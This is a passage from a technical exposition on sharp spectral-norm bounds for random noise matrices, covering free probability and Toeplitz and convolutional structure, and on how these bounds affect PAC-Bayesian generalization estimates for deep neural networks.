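In *Random Matrices, Intrinsic Freeness, and Sharp Non-Asymptotic Inequalities*, Bandeira (2025) uses a short proof of the upper bound to trace the logarithm to a count of pairings.

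1. The norm raised to the power $2p$ is at most the trace of $X^{2p}$, which adds up that power of all $h$ eigenvalues. This costs at most a factor of $h$. After we take the $2p$-th root, the factor is $h^{1/2p}$, which is at most 1.65 once $p\ge\ln h$.
2. Multiplying out $X^{2p}$ gives products of $2p$ coefficient matrices, each weighted by the expected product of the matching normal numbers. This expectation is zero unless the numbers match in pairs. The trace is therefore a sum over all ways to pair up $2p$ positions, and there are at most $(2p)^p$ of them.
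3. A pairing contributes most when the coefficient matrices commute, meaning that $A_iA_j=A_jA_i$. Even then it contributes at most $\sigma(X)^{2p}$ per eigenvalue. The $2p$-th root of $(2p)^p\sigma(X)^{2p}$ is $\sqrt{2p}\,\sigma(X)$, and setting $p\approx\ln h$ produces the factor $\sqrt{2\ln h}$.

If the matrices commute, the order of multiplication makes no difference, so all pairings contribute equally and the bound has the right size. If they do not commute, crossing pairings, in which two pairs interleave as in $A_iA_jA_iA_j$, can contribute much less.

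For example, let

$$A_1=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&-1\end{pmatrix},\qquad A_2=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Swapping the order of these two matrices changes the sign of their product, so $A_1A_2A_1A_2=-I$, and the four crossing terms $A_iA_jA_iA_j$ add up to zero. If we replace $A_2$ with the identity, which commutes with $A_1$, these terms add up to $4I$. Both pairs have $\sum A_i^2=2I$ and therefore the same $\sigma(X)$, but the average fourth power of an eigenvalue is 8 for the original pair and 12 after the replacement.

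For $h=1{,}000$ we can take $p=7$. There are 135,135 ways to pair 14 positions, and only 429 of them have no crossing. In general, the number of non-crossing pairings is at most $4^p$, whose $2p$-th root is 2. If the crossing terms cancel, a factor of 2 replaces the logarithm.

Tropp measured the cancellation with an alignment parameter $w(X)$, which is never larger than $\sigma(X)$, and proved

$$\mathbb E\lVert X\rVert_2\le3\sigma(X)(2e\ln h)^{1/4}+w(X)\sqrt{2e\ln h}.$$

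The first term still contains a logarithm, so this bound does not recover the value 2 for the symmetric matrix with independent entries. The parameter is also hard to compute, since it is a maximum over all triples of unitary matrices.

### Bounds that account for cancellation

For independent entries, Bandeira and van Handel solved the problem in 2016. Let $b_{ij}$ be the standard deviation of entry $(i,j)$ of a symmetric matrix. As Bandeira, Boedihardjo and van Handel (2021), in *Matrix Concentration Inequalities and Free Probability*, restate the result, for every $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1

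$$\mathbb E\lVert X\rVert_2\le(2+\varepsilon)\max_i\sqrt{\sum_jb_{ij}^2}+\frac{C}{\sqrt\varepsilon}\,\max_{ij}b_{ij}\sqrt{\ln h},$$

where $C$ is a constant. The main term is the scale of the largest row. The logarithm now multiplies only the largest single entry, which in a dense matrix is smaller than a row by a factor of $\sqrt h$. In a diagonal matrix, a row and its largest entry have the same size, so the logarithm keeps its full effect.

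The 2021 paper extended this result to dependent entries. Its authors measure dependence by $v(X)$, the square root of the spectral norm of the $h^2\times h^2$ covariance matrix of all the entries. For independent entries $v(X)$ is at most $\sqrt2$ times the largest standard deviation, and it is larger if many entries vary together. They prove that

$$\mathbb E\lVert X\rVert_2\le\lVert X_{\text{free}}\rVert+C\sqrt{v(X)\,\sigma(X)}\,(\ln h)^{3/4}.$$

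$X_{\text{free}}$ comes from free probability, a theory of random quantities that do not commute. We construct it by replacing each $g_i$ with a large independent random matrix and letting the size of these matrices go to infinity. This removes the crossing terms for any choice of the $A_i$, and the norm of $X_{\text{free}}$ lies between $\sigma(X)$ and $2\sigma(X)$. The bound is therefore within a constant factor of $\sigma(X)$, with no logarithm, when $v(X)(\ln h)^{3/2}$ is at most about $\sigma(X)$.

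Bandeira, Cipolloni and colleagues (2024) proved the matching lower bound in *Matrix Concentration Inequalities and Free Probability II. Two-Sided Bounds and Applications*, so $\mathbb E\lVert X\rVert_2$ differs from $\lVert X_{\text{free}}\rVert$ by at most the same error term. When that term is small, $\lVert X_{\text{free}}\rVert$ is close to the true norm and the bound cannot be improved further.

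The parameter $v(X)$ has a weakness that matters for layers with repeated weights. Suppose we place $n$ identical copies of $X$ along the diagonal of a larger matrix. The norm and $\sigma(X)$ stay the same, but $v(X)$ grows by a factor of $\sqrt n$. Bandeira, Kunisky and colleagues (2026), in *Matrix Concentration and Equivalent Operators on Fock Spaces*, removed this weakness with a bound that also has explicit constants:

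$$\mathbb E\lVert X\rVert_2\le2\sigma(X)+6\kappa(X)\sqrt{\ln h}.$$

To compute $\kappa(X)$, we form a block matrix whose block in row $i$ and column $j$ is $A_jA_i$, and take the square root of its largest eigenvalue. The result is never larger than $\sigma(X)$ or $v(X)$, and it equals $\sigma(X)$ when all the $A_i$ commute. Copying the matrix does not change $\kappa(X)$.

### Dense layers

The noise in a dense layer has independent entries of equal variance, so a simpler and older result is enough. It is usually credited to Davidson and Szarek, and Pitas, Vandergheynst and Davies (2018), in *PAC-Bayesian Margin Bounds for Convolutional Neural Networks*, use it in the following form. For a noise matrix with $n_1$ rows and $n_2$ columns,

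$$\Pr\big(\lVert U\rVert_2\ge\sigma(\sqrt{n_1}+\sqrt{n_2}+t)\big)\le e^{-t^2/2}.$$

The exponential has no dimensional factor in front of it. The expected norm is at most $\sigma(\sqrt{n_1}+\sqrt{n_2})$. Changing the entries by a matrix of Frobenius norm $s$ changes the spectral norm by at most $s$. Any function of independent Gaussian numbers with this property stays within a few $\sigma$ of its mean, however many numbers there are.

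Splitting the margin lemma's failure rate of 1/2 evenly over the $d$ layers allows each a failure probability of $1/2d$, so we set $t=\sqrt{2\ln(2d)}$. Every noise norm is then at most $c\sigma$ with

$$c=2\sqrt h+\sqrt{2\ln(2d)}.$$

The table compares this with Tropp's estimate $\sqrt{2h\ln(4dh)}$ for ten layers, in units of $\sigma$.

| Width $h$ | Tropp's estimate | Davidson–Szarek | True size, about $2\sqrt h$ | Tropp's estimate divided by true size |
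|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40.7 | 22.4 | 20.0 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 146 | 65.7 | 63.2 | 2.3 |
| 10,000 | 508 | 202 | 200 | 2.5 |

Tropp's estimate gets worse only slowly with width, since the ratio in the last column is $\sqrt{\ln(4dh)/2}$, which is about 3 even at a width of one million. The error is larger for layers that are far from square. For a final layer that turns 1,000 units into ten scores, the true norm is about $35\sigma$, and Tropp's inequality gives about $141\sigma$, four times as much.

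More general bounds do not improve on Davidson and Szarek's here. Pitas and colleagues quote a version of the Bandeira–van Handel bound with explicit constants. For $h=1{,}000$, that version gives about $113\sigma$ with the best choice of $\varepsilon$, and the 2026 bound with $\kappa(X)$ gives about $87\sigma$. Both bounds grow at the right rate with $h$, but their logarithmic terms are not yet small at this width.

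With the sharper value of $c$, the factor $2h\ln(4dh)$ in the KL divergence becomes approximately $4h$. This removes the logarithm of the width, and depth affects $c$ only through the small term $\sqrt{2\ln(2d)}$. In the ten-layer example, the complexity term, including all constants, falls from about 17,000 to about 7,700.

The factor $h$ remains because the spectral norm of the noise matrix $U$ is of order $\sigma\sqrt h$. Every column of $U$ has length about $\sigma\sqrt h$, and the spectral norm of a matrix is at least the length of its longest column, so no valid inequality could give a $c$ much below $\sqrt h$. The true value is close to $2\sqrt h$. A proof that adds equal, independent noise to every weight and controls it by its spectral norm therefore keeps an explicit factor $h$ in the generalization bound.

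### One filter

A convolutional layer slides a small filter along its input and applies the same weights at every position. Take a signal of length $h$ and join its ends, so that the filter wraps around. The layer's matrix is then circulant, meaning that each row is the row above it shifted by one place. If $S$ is the matrix that shifts a signal by one place, a filter with noise $u_0,\dots,u_{k-1}$ on its $k$ weights has the noise matrix

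$$U=\sum_{j=0}^{k-1}u_jS^j .$$

Powers of the same matrix commute, so in this case no crossing terms cancel. *Random Toeplitz Matrices* (2020) explains that the eigenvalues of a circulant matrix are the values of the polynomial $\sum u_jz^j$ at $h$ equally spaced points on the unit circle. The spectral norm is the largest of their absolute values.

Suppose first that the filter is as long as the signal, so $k=h$. A typical eigenvalue then has size $\sigma\sqrt h$, and the largest is bigger by a logarithmic factor. Onatski (2025), in *Precise asymptotics for the norm of large random rectangular Toeplitz matrices*, proves that the norm divided by $\sigma\sqrt{h\ln h}$ tends to 1. For a symmetric filter, the denominator is $\sigma\sqrt{2h\ln h}$, because the eigenvalues are real instead of complex, and the largest of many real Gaussian numbers is bigger than the largest of equally many complex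 ones with the same variance.

For one layer, Tropp's estimate is $\sigma\sqrt{2h\ln(4h)}$, which has the same leading behaviour as the norm of a symmetric circulant matrix. The inequality is essentially exact for symmetric circulant noise, so its logarithm cannot be removed.

Without wraparound, the filter runs off the ends of the signal and the layer's matrix is a Toeplitz matrix, which is constant along each diagonal. Meckes (2007), in *On the spectral norm of a random Toeplitz matrix*, showed that its expected norm also grows like $\sqrt{h\ln h}$. Sen and Virág (2013), in *The Top Eigenvalue of the Random Toeplitz Matrix and the Sine Kernel*, found the constant. For a symmetric Toeplitz matrix with independent weights of variance $\sigma^2$,

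$$\frac{\lVert U\rVert_2}{\sigma\sqrt{2h\ln h}}\to0.8288 .$$

The proof treats the Toeplitz matrix as one corner of a circulant matrix twice its size. The Fourier transform turns this larger matrix into a diagonal matrix of random numbers. Cutting out the corner mixes neighbouring numbers on that diagonal, so the norm comes from a small group of neighbouring large values instead of a single extreme one, and the constant falls below 1.

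Onatski extended the result to rectangular, non-symmetric Toeplitz matrices with $p$ rows and $n\ge p$ columns. The norm is close to $K\sigma\sqrt{p\ln n}$, where $K$ is 0.829 for a square matrix, 0.935 when $n=2p$ and 0.996 when $n=10p$. This approximation holds if $n/p$ grows more slowly than $\ln n$. Once $n$ exceeds a constant times $p\ln p$, the norm is about $\sigma\sqrt n$, with no logarithm, because an earlier theorem by Adamczak shows that the matrix stretches all directions in its row space almost equally.

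These constants apply to very large matrices, and Onatski warns that the convergence is slow. In simulations with 500 rows, the observed norms were often above the theoretical limits and varied considerably between draws.

The logarithm can disappear even when a matrix repeats its weights, if it repeats them less often than a Toeplitz matrix does. In a square Toeplitz matrix, the most frequent weight appears $h$ times. The 2021 paper by Bandeira and colleagues shows that, for any pattern of repeated weights, the logarithm disappears when no weight appears more than about $h/(\ln h)^3$ times. The 2026 bound raises this limit to about $h/\ln h$. For $h=1{,}000$, ignoring constants, the two limits are 3 and 145 appearances.

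### Treating a filter as a dense matrix

Real filters are much smaller than their input. For a $3\times3$ filter on a $32\times32$ image with one channel, $k=9$ and $h=1{,}024$. The layer's full matrix is $1{,}024\times1{,}024$, with nine nonzero entries in each row. A proof for dense layers would add independent noise to all 1,048,576 entries, although the layer has only nine weights.

| Noise | Method | Estimate of the noise norm |
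|---|---|---|
| On every matrix entry | Tropp: $\sigma\sqrt{2h\ln(4h)}$ | $131\sigma$ |
| On every matrix entry | Davidson–Szarek, leading term: $2\sigma\sqrt h$ | $64\sigma$ |
| On the nine weights | Tropp: $\sigma\sqrt{2k\ln(4h)}$ | $12.2\sigma$ |
| On the nine weights | Triangle inequality, on average | $7.2\sigma$ |

The last line holds because a shift preserves the length of every vector, so each power of $S$ has norm 1 and $\lVert U\rVert_2$ is at most $\sum|u_j|$. The absolute values of nine normally distributed weights add up to $7.2\sigma$ on average. The true norm is not far below this, since each column of $U$ contains the nine weights and has length $2.9\sigma$ on average.

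With Tropp's inequality in both cases, treating the layer as dense raises the estimate by a factor of $\sqrt{h/k}=10.7$. This error is separate from the logarithm, since even a perfect concentration inequality for dense matrices would give $64\sigma$, the actual norm of dense noise of that size. Putting noise only on the weights the layer has avoids the error.

For such a short filter, the logarithm of $h$ is not needed either, because the triangle inequality does not depend on the length of the signal. For longer filters, the polynomial $\sum u_jz^j$ has degree $k-1$ and cannot oscillate quickly between neighbouring points of the circle, so it is enough to check a number of points proportional to $k$, which gives a norm of order $\sigma\sqrt{k\ln k}$.

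### The correction by Pitas, Vandergheynst and Davies

Pitas and colleagues made this correction for two-dimensional layers with many channels. Let a layer have $a$ input channels, $b$ output channels, $q\times q$ filters and images of $N\times N$ positions. Each pair of input and output channels has its own filter, and each output channel is the sum of the filtered input channels.

Applying the Fourier transform to each channel turns every filter into a diagonal matrix. Reordering the rows and columns then makes the whole noise matrix block diagonal, with $N^2$ blocks, one for each frequency. Each block has only $b$ rows and $a$ columns. Each entry combines the $q^2$ weights of one filter, and the entries within a block are independent because each channel pair has its own filter.

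The norm of the whole matrix is the largest norm of any block. Pitas and colleagues split each block into its real and imaginary parts, apply the Davidson–Szarek bound to both, and take a union bound over all frequencies. Up to a constant of about 1.4, the result is

$$\lVert U\rVert_2\lesssim\sigma q\left(\sqrt a+\sqrt b+\sqrt{2\ln(2N^2/\tau)}\right)$$

with probability at least $1-\tau$. The number of positions $N^2$ appears only inside the logarithm, and the logarithm is added to the main term instead of multiplying it.

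A convolutional layer with 64 input and output channels, $3\times3$ filters and $32\times32$ images has 65,536 rows when written as a matrix. Dense noise on that matrix would have a norm of about $512\sigma$. For convolutional noise, the bound is $87\sigma$, using the constant 1.4 and a failure probability suitable for a ten-layer network, and the true norm is near $2\sigma q\sqrt a=48\sigma$.

With many channels, the coefficient matrices no longer commute, because each also moves signals between channels. The free-probability parameters reflect this to different degrees. Here $\sigma(X)$ is $24\sigma$, but $v(X)$ is at least $32\sigma$ because every weight appears 1,024 times, so the 2021 bound is no better than Khintchine's inequality. The 2026 parameter applies to each frequency block separately, and $\kappa(X)$ is at most $\sqrt2\,q\sigma=4.2\sigma$. The 2026 bound therefore has the same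 form as that of Pitas and colleagues, with a main term of order $q\sqrt a$ and a logarithmic term of order $q\sqrt{\ln h}$, but larger constants.

Pitas and colleagues then put their estimates into the proof of Neyshabur and colleagues. If all layers are convolutional with $a=b$, the factor $d^2h$ becomes $d^2q^2a$, ignoring logarithms. In the example, this replaces 65,536 with 576. They also sum the layers' separate noise norms, so one very wide layer no longer sets the estimate for all the others.

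They compared the old and new estimates for LeNet-5, a small classifier of handwritten digits, and for AlexNet and VGG-16, larger classifiers of ImageNet photographs. They assumed that every layer has a spectral norm of about 1. The complexity term then has the form $\sqrt{A/m}$, and the table gives the order of magnitude of $A$ without constants.

| Network | $A$ with dense noise | $A$ with convolutional noise |
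|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | $10^5$ | $10^4$ |
| AlexNet | $10^7$ | $10^5$ |
| VGG-16 | $10^8$ | $10^5$ |

The gain is smallest for LeNet-5, whose filters are large compared with its images. The old estimate implies that VGG-16 needs ten times as many training examples as AlexNet, while the new one puts them at the same level. The new estimate fits better with the fact that both networks generalize after training on the same dataset. But it depends heavily on the assumption about spectral norms, which Pitas and colleagues call "quite strong". They also acknowledge that, on real trained networks, their bound is still worse than counting parameters.

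They also studied an artificial layer with the same pattern of nonzero entries but a separate weight at every position. To their surprise, its noise norm has the same order, $\sigma q(\sqrt a+\sqrt b)$. The main term depends on the total variance in each row and column, which weight sharing does not change. But sharing makes the norm vary more from draw to draw, as they confirmed by simulating one-dimensional layers.

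Weight sharing helps more in the KL divergence. If the prior and the noise are distributions over filter weights, each weight contributes to the divergence only once. The written-out matrix repeats each weight at every position, so in the example its squared Frobenius norm is 1,024 times that of the filters.

### Sparse noise

In a sparse layer, most weights are fixed at zero and receive no noise. The entries of the noise matrix are still independent, but their variances are not equal, so the Davidson–Szarek bound does not apply. Adding noise to the zero entries would give a valid estimate, but one that is too large.

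If each row and column of a weight matrix has $s$ nonzero weights, the Bandeira–van Handel bound for independent entries shows that its spectral norm is at most about $2\sigma\sqrt s$ plus a constant times $\sigma\sqrt{\ln h}$. With 100 nonzero weights per row and a width of $h = 1{,}000$, the main term is $20\sigma$, compared with $63\sigma$ for a dense layer. Pitas and colleagues use this result to replace $h$ with $s$ in the generalization bound. In their experiments, removing 90% of the weights improved the estimates for fully connected layers only modestly.

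The logarithmic term is omitted for simplicity, but it is negligible only when $s$ is well above $\ln h$. With one nonzero weight per row, the matrix is diagonal up to a reordering of its rows, and its norm is about $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln h}$, which grows without limit as the layer widens.

In a PAC-Bayes bound, the KL divergence is infinite if the prior has noise on a weight and the posterior has none. The positions of the zero weights must therefore be fixed before training, or the proof needs a union bound over the possible patterns.

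### Correlated noise

The Davidson–Szarek bound assumes independent entries and can be too small when they are correlated. Suppose all the entries in a column are equal, with independent values of variance $\sigma^2$ for different columns. Every entry has the same variance as in a dense noise matrix, but the norm is about $\sigma h$ instead of $2\sigma\sqrt h$. At a width of 1,000, that is $1{,}000\sigma$ instead of $63\sigma$, so a proof that used the dense estimate here would be invalid.

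Bounds based on $\sigma(X)$ and $v(X)$ remain valid. For independent columns that all have covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the norm is of order

$$\sqrt{h\lVert\Sigma\rVert_2}+\sqrt{\operatorname{Tr}\Sigma}$$

with no logarithm. The example of equal entries has $\lVert\Sigma\rVert_2=h\sigma^2$, which gives the correct order, $\sigma h$. If the columns have different covariance matrices, the 2021 paper by Bandeira and colleagues adds a term with the largest $\lVert\Sigma_i\rVert_2^{1/2}$ times $(\ln h)^{3/2}$. The logarithm then matters only if some column has most of its variance in a few directions and no other column makes up for it.

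The logarithm can disappear even if no two entries are independent. The same paper considers Gaussian noise spread evenly over any linear subspace of the $h\times h$ matrices. If the subspace has dimension at least about $h(\ln h)^3$, out of a possible $h^2$, the norm is of order $\sigma(X)$. Correlated noise is useful in PAC-Bayes proofs that fit the noise to the network's sensitivity in different directions.

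### Heavy-tailed noise

All these estimates assume Gaussian noise, but some other distributions behave the same way. In *Universality and Sharp Matrix Concentration Inequalities*, Brailovskaya and van Handel (2022) prove that the spectrum of a sum of independent, mean-zero random matrices is close to that of a Gaussian matrix with the same covariances, provided every term is small compared with $\sigma(X)$. *Spectral Universality for Matrices with Non-Linear Correlated Entries* (2026) describes the argument as two comparisons, first of the sum with the Gaussian matrix and then of the Gaussian matrix with the free model.

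If $R$ is the largest norm that any single term can have, the bound gains two error terms, which are constants times

$$R^{1/3}\sigma(X)^{2/3}(\ln h)^{2/3}\qquad\text{and}\qquad R\ln h .$$

For noise that adds $+\sigma$ or $-\sigma$ to each weight at random, $R=\sigma$ and $\sigma(X)=\sigma\sqrt h$. Both error terms become negligible compared with $\sigma(X)$ as the width grows, so in very wide layers this noise has nearly the same norm as Gaussian noise.

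Heavy-tailed noise violates the condition on single terms because one entry can be extremely large. Suppose an entry exceeds $t$ in absolute value with probability proportional to $t^{-\alpha}$. The largest of the $h^2$ entries in a dense noise matrix is then of order $h^{2/\alpha}$, and the spectral norm is at least as large as any entry. For $\alpha<4$, the largest entry grows faster than $\sqrt h$, so it can determine the norm even if the variance is finite.

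A Toeplitz matrix has only about $h$ independent random weights, so its largest weight is of order $h^{1/\alpha}$. This grows faster than $\sqrt{h\ln h}$ only for $\alpha<2$, when the variance is infinite. Sen and Virág accordingly need slightly more than finite variance for their limit.

For noise with enough finite moments, Brailovskaya and van Handel replace the limit on $R$ with a truncation argument. They cut off very large values, apply the bound to what remains, and control the rare large values separately. A PAC-Bayes proof would also need a new KL term, since the one used so far holds only for Gaussian noise.

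## Why does the loss grow with depth?

Tropp's inequality overestimates the noise in a dense layer by a factor of two to three, and adding layers hardly changes this factor. In the product of spectral norms, however, the overestimates from separate layers multiply. For random weights, the product is hundreds or thousands of times too large at ten layers and more than $10^{28}$ times too large at a hundred.

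### Aligned and misaligned layers

A network without ReLUs computes $W_d\cdots W_1x$, so its Lipschitz constant is the norm of the product, $\lVert W_d\cdots W_1\rVert_2$. The generalization bounds instead contain the product of the norms, $\lVert W_d\rVert_2\cdots\lVert W_1\rVert_2$, which is at least as large. The two are equal only when each layer maps the direction it stretches most onto the direction the next layer stretches most.

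For example, suppose a layer rotates the plane by 45 degrees, then doubles the first coordinate and halves the second. Its spectral norm is 2, so the product of the norms for ten copies is 1,024. The norm of the product is 3.5, and adding more copies never raises it above that, because the rotations keep turning a stretched vector towards the direction that the layers shrink. Without the rotations, the norm of the product is 1,024. Both networks have the same ten spectral norms, so any formula that uses only those norms gives the same value for both.

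### Random linear layers

When the layers have random weights, nothing aligns them, and the product of their spectral norms is far larger than the factor by which the network stretches a typical input. Suppose each layer is an $h\times h$ matrix of independent normal entries with mean 0 and variance $1/h$. For large $h$, each layer has a spectral norm close to 2, so the product for ten layers is about $2^{10}=1{,}024$. But each layer preserves an input's squared length on average, and a typical input leaves a wide ten-layer network with nearly the same length.

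The norm of the product lies between these two values, much closer to the second. *Product of Ginibre matrices* (2011) gives the distribution of the squared singular values of such a product as $h$ goes to infinity. It covers the interval from 0 to

$$u_d=\frac{(d+1)^{d+1}}{d^d}.$$

This does not quite settle the norm, since a handful of singular values could lie above the interval without affecting the limiting distribution. Nait Saada and Naderi (2024), in *A simple proof of almost sure convergence for the largest singular value*, show that none do. With $d$ fixed and $h$ growing, the largest squared singular value converges to $u_d$ with probability 1. For ten layers, the norm of the product therefore tends to

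$$\sqrt{11^{11}/10^{10}}\approx5.3 .$$

The proof bounds the largest squared singular value by a sum of high powers of all of them, like the derivation of the logarithm in Khintchine's inequality. For large $h$, the average of the $k$-th powers tends to the Fuss–Catalan number

$$\frac{1}{dk+1}\binom{dk+k}{k},$$

which grows like $u_d^k$, apart from slower factors. For $d=10$ the first two Fuss–Catalan numbers are 1 and 11, so the squared singular values have mean 1 and variance 10. The product shrinks most directions and stretches a few of them a lot.

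The first layer can double the length of an input, but the direction of its output is random relative to the second layer, which therefore keeps the length roughly the same. An input that grows in several layers can't align fully with the direction that each of them stretches most. Pennington, Schoenholz and Ganguli (2017) note in *Resurrecting the sigmoid in deep learning through dynamical isometry* that $u_d$ is close to $ed$ for deep networks. The norm of the product therefore grows like $\sqrt{ed}$, while the product of norms grows like $2^d$.

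The complexity term in the PAC-Bayesian bound is proportional to the product of norms. In this ten-layer example, that makes the term about 190 times larger than if it were proportional to the norm of the product. The term shrinks only as $1/\sqrt m$, where $m$ is the number of training examples, so offsetting the factor of 190 takes about 37,000 times as many examples.

### Random ReLU layers

A ReLU sets about half of the units in a random network to zero. The usual initialization therefore doubles the variance of the weights to $2/h$, which preserves the length of the signal. Each layer then has a spectral norm of about $2\sqrt2$, and the product of the norms for ten layers is about $2^{15}=32{,}768$.

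Near a given input, a ReLU network is a linear map. Its matrix, the Jacobian, is the product of the weight matrices with the rows of inactive units set to zero. Pennington and colleagues calculated that for wide networks with this initialization and large depth $d$, the largest squared singular value of the Jacobian is about $2ed$. For ten layers, this gives the Jacobian a spectral norm of about 7.4, while the product of the weight matrices' spectral norms is about 4,400 times as large.

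| Depth | Linear: product of norms | Linear: norm of product | ReLU: product of norms | ReLU: norm of Jacobian at one input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 5.3 | 32,768 | 7.4 |
| 50 | $1.1\times10^{15}$ | 11.7 | $3.8\times10^{22}$ | 16.5 |
| 100 | $1.3\times10^{30}$ | 16.5 | $1.4\times10^{45}$ | 23.3 |

The Lipschitz constant of the network is the largest Jacobian norm over all inputs. It may exceed the value in the last column, because some other input might activate units whose weights happen to align. Geuchen, Stöger and colleagues (2023), in *Upper and lower bounds for the Lipschitz constant of random neural networks*, bounded this maximum for random ReLU networks with $n$ inputs, $d$ hidden layers and a single output. Their lower bound is of order $\sqrt n$, whatever the depth. Their upper bound contains the factor $(2\sqrt2)^d$, where $2\sqrt2$ is again the spectral norm of one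 layer. These bounds left open whether the true constant grows exponentially with depth.

For very wide networks it does not. Dirksen, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal estimates for the $\ell^p$-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks*, proved that, up to constant factors, the Lipschitz constant is

$$\sqrt{n\,(1+\ln d)}$$

if the units have no biases, which are constants added before the ReLU. Going from 10 to 100 hidden layers raises this expression by only 30%. It grows more slowly than the last column of the table because the table assumes as many inputs as units per layer. If the inputs are far fewer, the random layers stretch all input directions almost equally.

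The result requires a width of at least order $n\,d^6\ln(ed)$. For ten hidden layers, that is more than a million times the number of inputs, far wider than any network in use. With random biases from a fixed symmetric distribution such as a Gaussian, the upper bound of Dirksen and colleagues is of order $\sqrt n\,(\sqrt d+\sqrt{\ln h})$, which may not be the right rate but is not exponential in $d$.

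### Small errors in every layer

The product of norms is also very sensitive to small changes. If every layer's norm is too large by a factor of $1+\varepsilon$, the bound grows by a factor of $(1+\varepsilon)^d$.

| Error per layer | 10 layers | 100 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.10 | 2.7 |
| 10% | 2.6 | 13,800 |

The bound gets worse when the norms grow and the margins do not. Scaling up all the weights does not make it worse, because the margins grow too. But suppose that each layer has an input direction in which the training signals have no component. We can change the weights so that each layer stretches this direction by a factor 10% larger than the layer's previous spectral norm. All scores on the training data stay the same, but the product of the norms over a hundred layers rises by a factor of 13,800. We would then need about 190 million times as many training examples to get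 the same complexity term.

Underestimating the spectral norms can make the bound invalid. The standard way to compute a spectral norm is power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by $W$ and its transpose and measures how much $W$ stretches the result. This approaches the norm from below. If the estimate is 1% too low in each of a hundred layers, the computed product is about 37% of the true one.

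### Noise that shrinks with depth

The perturbation lemma requires $\lVert U_i\rVert_2\le\lVert W_i\rVert_2/d$, so doubling the depth halves the noise that each layer may receive relative to its weights. For arbitrary matrices, this requirement can't be relaxed by more than a constant factor. If every $W_i$ is the identity and every $U_i$ is the identity divided by $d$, the perturbations all act in the same direction and multiply the output by $(1+1/d)^d$, the largest factor the lemma allows. If the relative size of the perturbations were fixed instead, this factor would grow exponentially with depth.

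Independent random noise in different layers partly cancels. With identity layers and small noise, the change in the output is approximately $(U_1+\cdots+U_d)x$. The sum of $d$ independent Gaussian matrices is a Gaussian matrix with $d$ times the variance, so its norm is $\sqrt d$ times that of a single $U_i$, rather than $d$ times. With a hundred layers and noise of norm 0.01 in each, the output changes by at most about 10% of the input's length, while the lemma's bound is 270%.

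The factor $d^2$ in the theorem of Neyshabur and colleagues comes from adding the noise norms as if all the errors pointed in the same direction. If the errors added like independent noise, $\sigma$ could shrink as $1/\sqrt d$ instead of $1/d$. The factor would be $d$, and the complexity term would be smaller by a factor of $\sqrt d$, which is 10 for a hundred layers.

Huang, Niles-Weed and colleagues (2020), in *Matrix Concentration for Products*, proved an inequality that captures some of this cancellation. Let $Y_1,\dots,Y_d$ be independent random $h\times h$ matrices with nonzero means, and define

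$$v=\sum_{i=1}^d\frac{\mathbb E\lVert Y_i-\mathbb EY_i\rVert_2^2}{\lVert\mathbb EY_i\rVert_2^2},\qquad p=1+2\ln h .$$

The number $v$ adds up the noise of all the factors, each relative to its mean. If $v\le1/p$, then

$$\mathbb E\big\lVert Y_d\cdots Y_1-\mathbb E[Y_d\cdots Y_1]\big\rVert_2\le e\sqrt{pv}\,\prod_{i=1}^d\lVert\mathbb EY_i\rVert_2 .$$

For noisy weights, $Y_i=W_i+U_i$, which has mean $W_i$. In the example with a hundred identity layers and $h=1{,}000$, $v$ is 0.01 and the inequality limits the expected change to 105%. This is tighter than the lemma's 270% but still ten times the true value. With ten layers and noise of norm 0.1 in each, $v$ is 0.1, which exceeds $1/p\approx0.067$, so the inequality does not apply.

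Its assumptions limit its use for neural networks:

- The noise has to be small relative to the mean. A purely random weight matrix has mean zero, which makes $v$ infinite, so the inequality does not cover networks at initialization.
- The factors have to be independent. In a ReLU network, noise in one layer affects which units are active in the next, so the factors of the noisy Jacobian depend on one another.

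The logarithm of the matrix size also remains, through $p$, and the right side still contains a product of spectral norms, since $\mathbb EY_i=W_i$.

Huang and colleagues also consider factors of the form $I+X_i/d$, where the $X_i$ are independent with a common mean of norm $\mu$ and never deviate from it by more than $b$. The probability that the norm of the product exceeds $(1+s)e^\mu$ is then at most

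$$h\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{d\,\ln^2(1+s)}{2b^2}\right),$$

provided $\ln(1+s)\ge2b^2/d$. Here concentration improves with depth, because the noise in each factor shrinks like $1/d$ and partly cancels between factors.

For noise in a single layer, the norm of a product can replace part of the product of norms. Vershynin (2008), in *Spectral Norm of Products of Random and Deterministic Matrices*, proved that for a fixed matrix $A$ and a noise matrix $U$ with independent entries of standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected norm of $AU$ is at most a constant times

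$$\sigma\big(\lVert A\rVert_2\sqrt h+\lVert A\rVert_F\big).$$

In the random linear network, let $U$ be the noise in the first layer and $A$ the product of the nine layers after it. Then $\lVert A\rVert_2$ is about 5.1 and $\lVert A\rVert_F$ is about $\sqrt h$, so the expression is about $6\sigma\sqrt h$. Multiplying the separate norms gives $2^9\cdot2\sigma\sqrt h=1{,}024\,\sigma\sqrt h$. With ReLUs, $A$ depends on the input and on which units the noise switches on or off, so Vershynin's theorem does not apply directly.

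### When depth is comparable to width

The limits for random products assume a fixed depth and a growing width. In *Products of Many Large Random Matrices and Gradients in Deep Neural Networks*, Hanin and Nica (2018) let both grow together and found that the results then depend on the ratio $d/h$.

When an input of length 1 passes through random linear layers with Gaussian weights of variance $1/h$, each layer multiplies its squared length by an independent random factor with mean 1 and variance $2/h$. The logarithms of these factors add up, so after $d$ layers the logarithm of the squared length is approximately normal, with mean $-d/h$ and variance $2d/h$. For the Jacobian of a ReLU network applied to a fixed direction, the mean is $-5d/(2h)$ and the variance is $5d/h$.

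| Random ReLU network | Variance of the logarithm | Median squared length | Mean squared length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 layers of 1,000 units | 0.05 | 0.98 | 1 |
| 100 layers of 1,000 units | 0.5 | 0.78 | 1 |
| 100 layers of 100 units | 5 | 0.08 | 1 |

In the first network, the vector's length typically varies by about 11%. In the last one, most draws of the weights shrink the vector considerably, but a few stretch it so much that the mean squared length stays at 1.

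Hanin and Nica treat ReLU networks by using the symmetry of the weights around zero. Whatever signal enters a layer, each unit is active with probability 1/2, and we can replace the pattern of active units with independent coin flips without changing the distribution of the Jacobian's singular values. This restores the independence between layers. The replacement does not work for trained weights with added noise, because their distribution is centred on the trained values instead of zero.

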